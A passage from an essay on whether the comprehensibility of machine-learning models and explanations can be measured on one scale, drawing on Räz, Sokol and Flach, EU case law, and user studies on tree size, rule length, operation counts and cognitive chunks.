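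This objection applies mainly to narrow tests. Xuan and colleagues found the false conclusions by testing people, and other experimenters can do the same by adding questions that the explanation doesn't answer. Prediction tasks alone would not have revealed the problem.

### Felt and tested understanding

People's impressions of whether they understand an explanation are an unreliable guide, though they are easier to collect than measures of performance. In the experiment by Huysmans and colleagues, confidence and preference agreed with accuracy and speed. Xuan and colleagues got mixed results when they asked people how confident they were in each answer. People who answered correctly were more confident than those who didn't on statements that the explanations settled, but on statements they left open, people who wrongly thought they could tell were more confident than those who recognised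 that they couldn't.

Other experiments that Xuan and colleagues review also have conflicting results. Bove and colleagues found that giving people several examples of changes that would alter a prediction improved both their tested understanding and their satisfaction. Cheng and colleagues found that showing people the inner workings of a university admissions algorithm improved their test results but didn't make them feel they understood it better, possibly because there was too much information.

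Ratings are therefore a poor substitute for a test, especially when people may misunderstand without noticing. The effort ratings that Kruschel and colleagues collected for curves have the same weakness.

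## The view that no single scale exists

Supporters of the measures discussed so far treat comprehensibility as one quantity, though they disagree about how to measure it. Some researchers and philosophers reject that assumption for two separate reasons. First, if comprehensibility has several dimensions, one model can be better than another on some and worse on others, so neither is easier to understand overall, even for a single reader. Second, if the same explanation is clear to a loan officer and useless to a customer, each audience may have its own valid scale.

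The 16 "interpretable" methods in the benchmark by Billa and colleagues are interpretable for different reasons. Billa and colleagues sorted them by what mainly makes each one interpretable, using three notions from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, where Lipton concluded that interpretability is "not a monolithic concept". Trees are included because a person can work through the whole calculation (simulatability), linear models because each weight has a meaning of its own, and a method that predicts from the most similar past cases because its procedure is easy to understand.

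### Two ways to grasp a model

In *ML interpretability* (2024), the philosopher Tim Räz makes the most detailed case about models. He deliberately simplifies the problem by asking only how people grasp the function that turns inputs into outputs, setting aside how a model was trained and whether it is true to the world. He also starts with linear models and small decision trees, which almost everyone considers readable. If even these two have nothing in common that makes them readable, a measure for all model classes looks unlikely.

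Suppose a bank uses a linear model that sets credit limits at €500, plus €100 for every €1,000 of income and €200 for every year in the current job. People understand such a model through the form of its equation, in which each weight describes the effect of one feature and the effects add up. An employee who enters an income €1,000 higher for one applicant and sees the limit rise by €100 has learned the effect of income for every applicant. Räz points out that only linear models have this property, because only they have the same slope everywhere.

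Now suppose the bank uses a tree instead. Anyone who earns less than €20,000 gets a limit of €2,000. Above that income, people with less than three years in their job get €5,000 and everyone else gets €8,000. An employee who makes small changes to one applicant's income will usually see no change in the limit, and learning one group's limit doesn't reveal any other group's. To grasp the tree, the employee has to see how it divides the applicants and then look up the limit for each group. Räz describes this as working from the top down, whereas people can grasp a linear model from the bottom up.

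The contrast is less sharp for yes/no decisions, which Räz leaves for later work. When the bank writes Rule A (at least three of five conditions) as a points table, each condition met adds one point for every applicant, but whether that point changes the decision depends on the other four conditions. Rule B (condition 2 if condition 1 holds, otherwise condition 3) fits his description of trees well, because someone who knows how the bank treats applicants who meet condition 1 still knows nothing about how it treats the others.

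### The search for a shared property

Räz then looks for a mathematical property that both kinds of function share and that could explain why both are readable. He considers four candidates:

- **Linearity.** The tree's limits don't follow a straight line.
- **Smoothness.** The tree's limits change in sudden steps.
- **Continuity.** At an income of €20,000 the limit jumps from €2,000 to at least €5,000.
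- **Monotonicity** (the output never changes direction as a feature rises). This tree happens to have it, but an equally small tree could give middle incomes a lower limit than either low or high ones.

The only functions that belong to both families are constants, such as a limit of €3,000 for everybody. A tree produces them when it has no splits, and a linear model does when all its weights are zero. Räz calls these functions maximally interpretable, but they are useless to a bank.

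Ruling out four candidates doesn't prove that there is no fifth. One could count the straight pieces that make up a function. The linear model has one piece and the tree has three flat ones, so the count applies to both. But a linear model with 81 features would also score 1 and rank as simpler than a tree with a single split. The count also ignores the shape of the pieces. Räz cites a standard textbook's observation that if we cut the space of cases into arbitrary rectangles, the regions can be complicated to describe. A tree avoids this because the splits leading to a region describe it. To fix these problems, we would also need the number of features and some measure of the regions' shapes, which makes three quantities instead of one.

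In a later chapter, *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, Räz (2024) states flatly that simplicity "has no formal characterization". This claim is stronger than his case studies can support, but they do show that the obvious candidates for a common property fail, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks one exists.

### Four dimensions and a partial order

From these cases and two more general kinds of model, Räz extracts four dimensions. A model becomes harder to understand as

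- the number of inputs grows,
- the model itself gets larger,
- the effects of single features become less linear, and
- the interactions between features involve more features or become more complicated.

Three of these resemble the measures that Molnar and colleagues proposed in 2019 and also left uncombined.

Without a way to weigh the four dimensions against each other, we can call one model easier to understand than another only if it is at least as good on all four and better on at least one. This is a partial order, meaning that it ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. If the dimensions were independent and ties never occurred, one model would be better on all four in only 2 of 16 cases, so seven in eight pairs would be unranked. In practice the dimensions are somewhat correlated, since a model with fewer inputs is often smaller too, so the share of unranked pairs is probably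 lower.

A partial order is still useful. Räz places deep neural networks at the bad end of all four dimensions, so they rank below any small tree or short linear model. The order doesn't help with closer choices, such as the one between Rule A and Rule B. Rule B has fewer conditions but can have stronger interactions, so neither ranks above the other.

Räz's list of four dimensions may also be too short, because none of them covers whether a model's variables mean anything to the reader. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) separates the interpretability of the variables from that of the model's structure. Adding a dimension can leave more pairs of models unranked.

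### How MARS adds two kinds of simplicity

One of Räz's more general models, multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), is an attempt to combine the linear and tree approaches. The statistician Jerome Friedman published it in 1991. Its building blocks are bent lines. One block might be zero for incomes up to €20,000 and rise steadily from there. The bend, called a knot, divides the cases much as a split in a tree does. MARS adds up these blocks as a linear model would, and it can multiply them to represent interactions.

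The program first builds a model that is too large and then removes terms one at a time, which gives a series of smaller models. To choose among them, it weighs each model's error against its complexity. In the usual textbook version, the complexity is

$$M = r + cK$$

where *r* is the number of terms, *K* is the number of knots, and *c* is the price of a knot in terms. Räz's point is that this is a sum of two different kinds of simplicity, one from linear models and one from trees, and that no theory determines how to weight them.

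The weight given to each knot, *c*, can decide which of two models counts as simpler. A model with seven terms and three knots has a complexity of 7 + 3*c*, and one with five terms and four knots has 5 + 4*c*. At *c* = 1, the second is simpler, with 9 against 10. At *c* = 3, a common setting, the first is simpler, with 16 against 17. Users can choose the setting that predicts new cases best, as Räz notes, but this does not show whether a reader finds a knot three times as hard to understand as a term.

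MARS may encourage someone who wants a single scale, because the software works with a chosen weight. A hospital that needs a bedside score could likewise decide how much each extra input, curve or interaction matters to its staff. A weighted sum of the four dimensions would then rank every pair of models.

This reply works for the hospital, but it doesn't produce a common measure, because a bank with other needs would choose other weights and could rank the same two models in the opposite order. Even for a single purpose, a fixed weight treats every interaction of a given degree as equally hard to understand, which Räz argues is wrong. Small trees often contain interactions among three or more features, which nobody can plot, yet the trees remain readable because each interaction is just a series of yes/no questions. The right weight for an interaction therefore depends on the model class,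 a dependence that a common scale was supposed to remove.

Räz adds that a threshold would not avoid the difficulty. A regulator could declare a model interpretable if it reaches some fixed degree of interpretability, but the regulator would first need a single scale for measuring that degree, and then a principled reason for setting the threshold at a particular point.

### The argument from the reader

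Even a perfect account of models would leave out the person reading. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, put the reader into their definition:

$$\text{Explainability} = \text{Reasoning}(\text{Transparency} \mid \text{Background Knowledge})$$

The vertical bar means "given", as in probability theory. Understanding is the result of reasoning about what the model reveals, given what the reader already knows. The terms in the equation aren't numbers, so it can't be used to calculate a score, but it shows what a score would depend on. Sokol and Flach write that to learn from a linear model, people need to know what a coefficient means, why the features should be on the same scale and what happens when two features are correlated. For a small tree, people need to know how to follow the branches and what the features mean.

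When a decision tree is too large for a reader to follow, a program can do the reasoning by searching the tree for a neighbouring leaf with a different prediction and reporting only the difference. A tree that is incomprehensible as a diagram may therefore be clear to a reader who can question it through a program.

*ContextualSHAP* (2025) gives a small example of how readers differ. Seven people, a mix of doctors and laypeople, saw a SHAP chart of feature contributions alone, with a generic text, or with a text adapted to the reader's background. They rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that they had understood the model's reasoning. The laypeople's ratings averaged 1.6 for the chart alone, 3 with the generic text and 3.8 with the adapted text. The doctors' ratings averaged 3, 4 and 4.

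Ratings from seven people, with no tests, are hardly evidence of anything general. Still, both groups rated the chart alone lowest. Readers' scores can differ widely while the order of the explanations stays the same, and if the order never changed, a common ranking would still be possible. The argument from the reader therefore works only if the order sometimes reverses. That seems likely, since a statistician may well prefer a regression formula to a page of worked examples, while most customers would prefer the examples.

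Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *See What I Mean?*, offer a more elaborate model of the reader called CUE (Cognitive Understanding of Explanations). In its three stages, the reader perceives the parts of an explanation, forms a mental picture of its content, and then connects that picture to the behaviour of the machine-learning model. Success depends on the display, the reader's goals, and the reader's knowledge of both the subject and how to read such displays.

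Yet Labarta and colleagues also call understandability "an inherent property of the explanation", which seems to contradict the rest of what they say. The two ideas are compatible if the property belongs to the explanation but whether a person understands the explanation also depends on that person. However, CUE doesn't include a way to measure the property itself.

Their experiment supports CUE only weakly. They showed 455 online workers 16 images with heatmaps, which use colour to mark the areas that influenced an image classifier, and asked whether the classifier's prediction was correct. The heatmaps came in three colour schemes, one of them designed for colour-blind people. The 78 participants who reported a visual impairment were less confident and reported more effort than the others, and the colour-blind scheme didn't remove these differences. Participants reported 73% confidence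 on average, but their accuracy was 51.4%, about what guessing would give, and neither colour scheme nor visual impairment affected it significantly. The experiment shows that the same heatmap feels harder to some people than to others, but if hardly anyone could use the heatmaps, it can't show that some people understood them better.

### Intelligibility in European law

European law requires comprehensible explanations but does not specify a measure of comprehensibility. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to tell people how their data is used in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form", particularly when the information is for children. The standard therefore takes the reader into account.

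In the leading case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had found her not creditworthy. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the credit agency should give her, among other things, the mathematical formula behind her score and her exact value for each factor. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. The agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her data it used. The Court of Justice suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

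So an explanation with perfect fidelity can fail the legal test. The court gave no maximum length, reading level or pass mark, and left it to the national court to judge the explanation. It based its standard on the explanation's purpose, which is to let people understand a decision well enough to express their view of it and contest it. The ruling shows that a legal duty to be understood can exist before anyone knows how to measure understanding. It doesn't show that a measure is impossible, since courts apply words like "reasonable" every day without one. A measure might still improve these judgments, because people in the experiment by Xuan and colleagues often misunderstood the kind of sentence that the court suggested.

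### A standard reader

The obvious reply to the argument from the reader is to choose a standard reader. Teachers and publishers have done this with texts for decades. A readability formula such as Flesch–Kincaid converts a text's average sentence and word length into an American school grade. People understand "grade 8" to mean a typical pupil, even though real pupils differ. A bank could likewise define three standard readers: an adult with no training in statistics who wants to know how to get a loan, a loan officer, and an auditor. Each explanation would then have three scores instead of thousands.

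This answers much of the argument from the reader, though people would have to agree on the standard. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts assessed explanations of the kind the GDPR requires and found them hard to understand. Some judged for the "average person" and others for themselves, including one who objected, "but I am a lawyer".

Räz suggests a different standard. He writes that in science, whether people can grasp an explanation depends on consensus in the scientific community, not on each individual. This standard isn't fully objective, because the community can disagree or be wrong, but it doesn't depend on one reader's mood. It may suit researchers but is less helpful for a bank's customers. Räz acknowledges that a simplified version for laypeople can mislead them unless they know what it leaves out, and that telling them everything it leaves out brings back the overload.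 He considers pairing the simplified version with an expert's guidance, but this takes far more resources than one version for everybody.

Even with a standard reader, models of different forms are hard to compare. Readability formulas need words and sentences, just as counting leaves needs a tree, so they can't assign a school grade to a points table. To compare a points table with a tree, the bank would still have to test people who match its standard reader, and the ranking would hold only for the task those people were given.

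### Whether comprehensibility is a well-defined goal

If comprehensibility is several things, perhaps researchers should stop pursuing it under one name. The philosopher Maya Krishnan comes close to this view in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She argues that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can check whether a technical property, such as having few rules, correctly defines interpretability. She also argues that people usually want interpretability for another purpose, such as avoiding discrimination, and that there may be other ways to achieve that purpose. For example, a bank could look for discrimination by comparing approval rates for equally qualified men and women, without anyone reading the model.

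In a summary of *Against Interpretability*, Andrea Pedeferri (2021) notes that Krishnan also identifies a confusion between the causes of an output and a justification for it. A trace of the signals inside a neural network is like the answer of someone who is asked for their reasons and describes their neurons firing. Krishnan adds that she has not made "a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts".

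Räz accepts that interpretability is heterogeneous but denies that it is therefore ill-defined or has no standards. He argues that once we know the kind of model, we can state clearly what people understand about it and how. He compares this to mathematics, where different theorems need different methods of proof, yet mathematicians can check whether each proof is acceptable.

The comparison with proofs partly supports Räz's view, since it explains why it makes sense to say that one tree is easier to follow than another, even if nobody can say how trees compare with points tables. But proofs by different methods all have to meet the same requirement, which is that every step follows from what came before. Räz has not identified such a requirement for models, so his "clear" cases remain separate from one another. They are also less clear than he suggests, because his dimensions can conflict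 within one class, as when one tree has fewer leaves than another but uses more features.

Räz replies that interpretability is valuable because people can't challenge a prediction unless they know what the model does. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly about the right to contest a decision. Krishnan could accept this and point out that understanding is still only a means, so the bank should measure the end directly, for example by checking whether customers who were wrongly refused can find the error and get it reversed. This test would work for a tree, a points table or a letter, but it would measure the customer's persistence and the bank's complaints procedure as well as the explanation.

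## Does a smaller explanation make for better understanding?

Even people who reject a common scale usually grant that a tree with five leaves is easier to understand than one with fifty, but for a long time hardly anyone tested this. In 2000 the machine-learning researcher Michael Pazzani complained that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible, a remark that Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim quote in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*. In most experiments since then, people have done better with the smaller explanation when the sizes differed a lot. But their speed seems to depend on how much of the explanation they have to go through to answer a question, which is often much less than the whole.

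### Trees and the path to the answer

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) asked 69 people 98 questions about trees that sort animals into classes such as mammals, birds and fish. The participants were data-mining researchers, computing students and other IT specialists in Slovenia and Croatia. The trees had between 3 and 11 leaves, and each test in a tree had two to four possible answers. The tasks were to classify an animal, work out what would have to change for it to belong to another class, check a statement against the tree, and find an unusual property within a class, such as birds that can't fly. Seventeen of the participants did only the first task.

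Piltaver and colleagues varied the size and shape of the tree and also the question depth, their term for the depth of the deepest leaf that people need to answer a question. Rule A, for example, approves a loan if at least three of five conditions hold. In the 20-leaf tree for this rule, an applicant who meets the first three conditions reaches a leaf after three tests, while one who meets only the first, second and fifth needs all five tests.

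Question depth mattered most. In the classification task, going one step deeper, with the same number of leaves and branches, made people significantly slower in 13 of 18 comparisons, and they rated the deeper questions significantly harder in 16. Adding leaves had a weaker effect, and only on nontrivial questions, where the answer lay some way down the tree or the tests had more than two answers. This makes sense because someone who follows a short path never has to read the other leaves. The gap between the two effects was smaller when people had to check a statement or look for an unusual property, since both tasks involve searching more of the tree.

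The depth and size of the trees had little effect on accuracy. People classified 97.6% of the animals correctly, so if comprehensibility means making few mistakes, the trees were about equally comprehensible for that task. In the harder tasks, accuracy tended to fall with depth, but not significantly. Accuracy differed far more between groups of readers, with data-mining experts finding 89% of the unusual properties and students 64%. Putting a statement in the negative also made it harder to check than adding leaves, depth or branches did.

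### Two metrics for trees

Piltaver and colleagues proposed two metrics that take the paths into account:

$$c_1 = \sum_{\text{leaves } l} w_l\, d_l \qquad\qquad c_2 = \sum_{\text{leaves } l} w_l \sum_{\text{tests } i \text{ on the path to } l} b_i$$

Here *d*ₗ is the depth of a leaf, *b*ᵢ is the number of possible answers to a test, and *w*ₗ is a weight that the user chooses, for example to give more importance to common cases. Rule B depends on condition 2 if condition 1 holds and on condition 3 otherwise, so its tree has four leaves at depth 2. With every weight set to 1, the tree scores 8 on the first metric and 16 on the second. Rule A's tree scores 90 and 180. The second score is always double the first when every test has two answers, so the metrics can rank trees differently only if some tests have more.

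If each leaf's weight is the share of cases that end there, the first metric is the same as CREP for a tree.

To check the metrics, the researchers had people rate 11 trees for comprehensibility and compared the average ratings with several measures.

| Measure | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| Number of leaves | 0.97 |
| Second metric, weighted by share of cases | 0.94 |
| Second metric, equal weights | 0.90 |
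| Number of nodes | 0.88 |
| First metric, equal weights | 0.74 |
| Depth of the tree | 0.57 |
| Number of answers per test | 0.17 |

The plain leaf count matched the comprehensibility ratings better than either new metric did. That is good evidence for counting leaves, at least in trees with no more than 11 of them, but asking people for ratings favours the leaf count. Someone rating a tree has no particular question to answer and so judges the whole tree, whereas a customer who wants to know about one application follows one path. An auditor who has to check every path is closer to the person giving a rating. The ratings also measure how comprehensible the trees felt, not how well people used them. Both new metrics add up paths to leaves, so neither can be used to score a points table.

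### Two features or eight

A linear model uses every feature in every prediction, so nobody can skip part of the formula. The largest experiments on this kind of model are in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, where Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 people in the United States to estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some people saw the formula with its weights, and others saw only which features it used. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same price for nearly all the apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

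In the first two experiments, people first had to guess what price the model would give. Those who could see the two-feature formula did best, while those who could see the eight-feature formula did worst, even compared with people who saw no formula. For this task, a smaller model clearly helped, provided that people could see how it worked.

The advantage didn't extend to other tasks. The model's prices were more accurate than people's own estimates, so people should have stayed close to them. But those with the visible two-feature formula followed the model no more closely than those with the hidden eight-feature one. In the first experiment, the two-feature group reported more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but in the second, which used lower prices, the difference was not significant.

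In the test of spotting errors, the model valued a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment far too highly because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who saw the formula corrected this mistake less than people who didn't, and the number of features made little difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In a later experiment, they showed some participants a warning about the layout, and the harm from seeing the formula largely disappeared.

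A bank's shortest points table could therefore be the easiest for staff to predict without helping them catch a bad decision. Explanations can also make people more likely to accept an AI's decision, even when it is wrong. Bansal and colleagues found this in a study of more than 1,500 people, which Paterakis and colleagues describe.

In the apartment experiments, people with the two-feature model could see six facts that the model ignored, which may have made it look crude. That could explain why they didn't follow it more closely, but not why they predicted its output so well.

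### When people choose the larger model

In 2011 Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson asked students to compare pairs of models and say which was more understandable. (Piltaver and colleagues give the number of students as 50, and Fürnkranz and colleagues give it as 100.) Six algorithms had produced the models from two data sets, some as trees and some as rules. One data set was about labour contracts, which the students probably knew something about, and the other was about prescribing contact lenses, which they probably didn't.

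The students found trees more understandable than rules. They preferred smaller models for the contact lens data but larger ones for the labour contract data. Allahyari and Lavesson suggest that people who know a subject may follow a decision better when the model shows more of the steps. That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because the data sets differed in other ways and the larger models often came from different algorithms. The students also gave opinions on the models without having to use them, so a larger model may have seemed clearer without being easier to apply.

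Alex Freitas, a computer scientist who reviewed the comprehensibility of several model classes, objected to using size as the only criterion because counting the parts leaves out what they mean.

Comparisons collected by Piltaver and colleagues support this objection. People compared two trees at a time on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 meant that one tree was much more comprehensible than the other.

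| Comparison | Average preference for the first |
|---|---|
| Coloured diagram or plain text | 2.31 |
| 4 leaves or 10 leaves | 1.92 |
| Meaningful names or random names | 1.54 |

Cutting a decision tree from ten leaves to four made it easier to understand, but turning plain text into a diagram helped more, and using sensible names helped almost as much. Neither the diagram nor the names change the number of leaves. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) presents a questionnaire that tries to measure how well people understand each feature of a data set, which leaf counts don't capture. A designer could use the questionnaire to choose between two trees with the same number of leaves.

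A short explanation can also take a lot of work to follow. The cartoonist Randall Munroe came up with driving directions in which you take every left turn unless it leads to a prime-numbered highway or a street with a president's name. They fit in a sentence, but a driver would rather have a page of ordinary directions. Some researchers therefore use size only as a first filter. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a team trained language models in which small groups of connected parts, called circuits, carry out particular tasks. The paper calls circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", and the team spent about a day on each of several circuits, checking by hand that a person could understand it.

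### Plausible or comprehensible

Much of the evidence for longer explanations concerns plausibility rather than comprehensibility. Fürnkranz and colleagues call one model more plausible than another if people are more likely to accept it, whether or not they find it easier to apply. In a 1993 study, doctors rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short. They preferred an explanation that showed how much each feature counted for or against the diagnosis. Nothing suggests that they found the short rules hard to follow.

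To test whether people prefer short rules, Fürnkranz and colleagues recruited 258 online workers in the United States, Britain and Canada. The workers saw pairs of rules that differed in length but covered about the same number of cases with similar accuracy. For example, one rule might classify a mushroom as edible by its smell, and the other by its gills, stalk, ring and spores. The workers said which rule was more plausible and how strongly they preferred it.

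The researchers collected 1,002 judgments on 158 pairs of rules and calculated the rank correlation between length and plausibility, on a scale from −1 to 1. It was close to zero for rules about traffic accidents (0.05) and films (−0.01). It was 0.20 for quality of life in cities and 0.37 for mushrooms, so people favoured the longer rules in both. They did not significantly favour the shorter rules in any of the four subjects.

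Misreading "and" may explain some of the preference for longer rules. In everyday speech, "she invited friends and colleagues" includes people who are only one or the other, so a reader might think that an extra condition makes a rule apply to more cases. When the researchers repeated the test with workers who had passed questions on the logical meaning of "and", the correlation vanished for cities but only dropped to 0.28 for mushrooms. Perhaps it remained for mushrooms because a long list of a poisonous mushroom's properties seems to show more knowledge than a single clue does.

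These results are good evidence that people don't always find the shortest rule the most convincing. They aren't evidence against using size as a proxy for comprehensibility, because nobody in the experiment had to apply a rule. Fürnkranz and colleagues accept that the shorter rules may well be easier to read. It is therefore risky to treat evidence of how convincing an explanation is as evidence of how comprehensible it is, or the reverse. A bank that adds conditions to an explanation because customers find the longer version more believable may make the explanation harder to use.

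### Explanations in words

Recent studies have looked at explanations in ordinary sentences, which have no leaves or weights to count. *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) reports a test in which people read two explanations of why a program had scheduled meetings at certain times. The longer one cited more of the participants' preferences. In one group, 64.1% found the shorter explanation easier to understand. As in the study of students' preferences, this figure reflects the readers' opinions of the explanations.

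Evidence from real conversations comes closer to measuring performance, but it is harder to interpret. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) examined what students wrote after a language model replied to their confusion. Each additional 100 words in the reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student then showed understanding, and about 10% higher odds of renewed confusion. The study did not vary length experimentally, and very confused students probably get longer replies, so length may not be the cause. Concrete detail was associated with better understanding even after controlling for length. If both patterns are causal, shortening an explanation by cutting concrete detail could make it worse.

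In conversations about finance, *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) found that the effect of length depended on how readable the AI's answer was. Among answers with long words and sentences, longer ones coincided with fewer signs of misunderstanding. The extra text may have explained the difficult terms, but this study did not control length either.

There is some evidence of a useful size range for explanations made of concepts, such as the objects that led a program to label a photograph. According to *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues found that people were most accurate with at most eight concepts, and recommended never showing more than 32. That limit can't be converted into a number of decision-tree leaves or words.

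### From one model class to another

Within one class of model, findings can carry over to a new subject. In *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues (2024) taught people rules from decision trees for recognising suspected cases of cancer. People's understanding of the rules was related to characteristics of the tree. The researchers used the results to train a program that predicts comprehension and picks a suitable tree. When they tried the program on Crohn's disease, people's understanding and performance also improved. Both tests used trees, so they don't show whether the program's predictions would help with a points table.

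Slack and colleagues made the most direct attempt to find a measure that carries over between model types, in an experiment where people worked through models by hand. To predict people's accuracy with any model, they counted the basic operations a computer performs to reach one prediction. Each participant saw a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, all trained on made-up data with two to five features. For each model, participants worked out the output for one case and then said what it would be after a small change to the case. The analysis covered the 930 people who passed an arithmetic check and said they had really tried.

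| Model | First answer correct | Answer after the change correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50% on either question, so people did no better than chance at predicting the effect of a change in the neural network. Overall, people took longer when a model needed more operations. But accuracy clearly fell with the number of operations only among trees. The other two classes showed no clear trend. Their operation counts also didn't overlap, so it's impossible to tell whether the network was harder because it needed more operations or because it was a network.

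The tree result agrees with the finding about question depth, because the two measures are nearly the same thing. In the example that Slack and colleagues give, a case that ends at depth 5 takes 17 operations and one that ends at depth 10 takes 32. Both figures fit a simple formula:

$$\text{operations} = 3 \times \text{depth} + 2$$

For each test, the program looks up a feature, checks whether it has reached a leaf, and chooses a branch. It does one more look-up and check at the leaf.

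Counting operations has an advantage over the measures of behaviour that Molnar and colleagues proposed, because it can give two forms of the same rule different scores. Rule A's 20-leaf tree takes about 14 operations on average, by the formula. As a points table, Rule A takes roughly ten: five look-ups, four additions and a comparison with the threshold. By this count the table is easier, as most people would expect.

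Rule B's tree takes eight operations, slightly fewer than Rule A's table. But four of those eight only check whether a branch has ended, which a person can see at a glance. Without these checks Rule B takes four operations, less than half as many as the table, although neither explanation has changed. The comparison also assumes that adding a point is as hard as choosing a branch. In the experiment, people using the logistic regression had to multiply by numbers such as −0.26, which surely takes more effort than checking whether a number is above a threshold. Estimating how difficult each kind of operation is might solve this, but that would require an experiment in which trees and linear models need similar numbers of steps, and Slack and colleagues didn't have one.

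## Is there a common unit? Cognitive chunks and structure

Slack and colleagues could count the operations in a tree and in a points table, but they couldn't measure how hard each kind of operation is for a person. Psychologists have a unit that might help, the cognitive chunk, which is a piece of information that a person holds and handles as a whole. If we could count the chunks in every tree, points table and paragraph, we could compare explanations of any form.

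### Seven chunks or four

People who hear a list once can repeat only a few items. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, put the limit at about seven chunks and explained that people can remember more items by recoding them, or regrouping them into larger units. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the letters CIAFBINSA. A reader who knows the American security agencies can remember the letters as three chunks, CIA, FBI and NSA, while someone who has never heard of the agencies has to remember nine separate letters.

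Researchers who design explanations often quote seven as a limit, but Miller was less sure of it. He ended his article by comparing it with other famous sevens, such as the seven seas, and suspected that the match was "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, calls seven a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and argues from a wide range of data that the real limit is three to five chunks. He adds that such limits are useful only if researchers carefully describe the conditions in which they appear.

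An explanation strains memory less if the reader can still see the page. A customer with Rule A (approve if at least three of five conditions hold) in front of her only has to remember how many conditions she has met so far. A rule with 20 conditions would take her longer but would hardly strain her memory more. The memory limit matters when people work from memory, as some doctors do with their scores, or when they try to grasp a whole rule at once.

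The number of chunks in Rule A also depends on the reader. Someone used to majority votes can treat "at least three of five" as one chunk. Someone who sees only the ten equivalent if-then rules and doesn't spot the pattern has to remember ten rules with 30 conditions in total. If that person then notices that the rules list every way of picking three conditions out of five, the ten chunks become one.

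### Load, relations and formulas

Psychologists have also tried to measure how chunks fit together. In the 1980s John Sweller developed cognitive load theory to explain why some teaching materials overwhelm students. In this theory, some load comes from the material itself and some from poor presentation. The load from the material grows with the number of elements a learner must consider together, so Rule B (condition 2 if condition 1 holds, otherwise condition 3) imposes more of it than three unrelated facts. But an element is whatever the learner already knows as a unit, so counting elements requires first identifying the learner's chunks. In practice, researchers often ask people to rate their effort instead.

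Graeme Halford measures a task's relational complexity by counting the variables a person must relate at the same time. In a 2005 experiment, he and three colleagues asked people to interpret bar charts showing interactions between variables. People became slower and less accurate when the number of variables rose from three to four, and with five they did no better than chance.

People can get around this limit by working in steps. Taken all at once, Rule A relates six variables: five conditions and a decision. A reader who keeps a running count relates only three at a time: the total so far, the next condition and the new total. Rule B relates four variables if taken all at once, but a reader who checks condition 1 first needs only one other condition after that. An analyst therefore can't calculate relational complexity without knowing how the reader will work through the explanation.

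Jacob Feldman's measure, published in 2000, depends only on a concept's logic. He counted the conditions in the shortest formula that expresses the concept with "and", "or" and "not", and found that concepts with longer formulas are harder for people to learn. Rule B takes four conditions: "1 and 2, or 3 and not 1". We can write Rule A with 15 by grouping its conditions, and a theorem about such formulas shows that it needs at least nine.

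Rule B is much simpler by this measure, but Rule A would need only five conditions if the formula could also use "at least three of". Feldman's measure therefore depends on the choice of language, as description length does. His participants also had to work out each concept from examples, whereas a bank's customers read the finished rule.

### Five factors

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest five properties of an explanation that may affect how useful it is to people, whatever method produced it:

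- **Form of the units.** They may be raw features, prototypes (typical past cases), or combinations that mean something to an expert, such as "neurological disorder" for a group of diseases.
- **Number of units.** Ten prototypes may be much more to take in than ten features, because a prototype can contain far more information.
- **Composition.** An explanation can define a new unit and then use it, which limits how much people have to process at one time.
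- **Monotonicity and other interactions.** Meeting another condition never hurts an applicant under Rule A. Under Rule B, meeting condition 1 helps some applicants and harms others.
- **Uncertainty.** Some explanations include probabilities, which people may not understand well.

Doshi-Velez and Kim offer these as hypotheses for experiments and don't combine them into a score. They use "cognitive chunk" in two senses. In this list, chunks are the basic units of the explanation. In their discussion of expertise, chunks are the groups into which a person organises information, so a clinician may group autism and ADHD as developmental diseases while a layperson sees two conditions. An analyst can count the first kind of chunk by looking at the explanation, but Miller's and Cowan's limits apply to the second kind.

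### What new terms cost the reader

Two related experiments measured the effect of adding chunks. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) showed 600 online workers rules about what food an alien likes or what medicine it needs. Because the aliens were invented, nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The workers had to check whether a recommendation followed from the rules.

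Some of the rules defined new terms. One explanation defined "windy" as "checking the news or coughing" and then used "windy" in a later rule. The researchers varied the number of new terms from one to five. They also compared rules that used a named term with rules that repeated its definition in full. Other participants saw rule sets that varied in length or in how often they repeated the relevant conditions.

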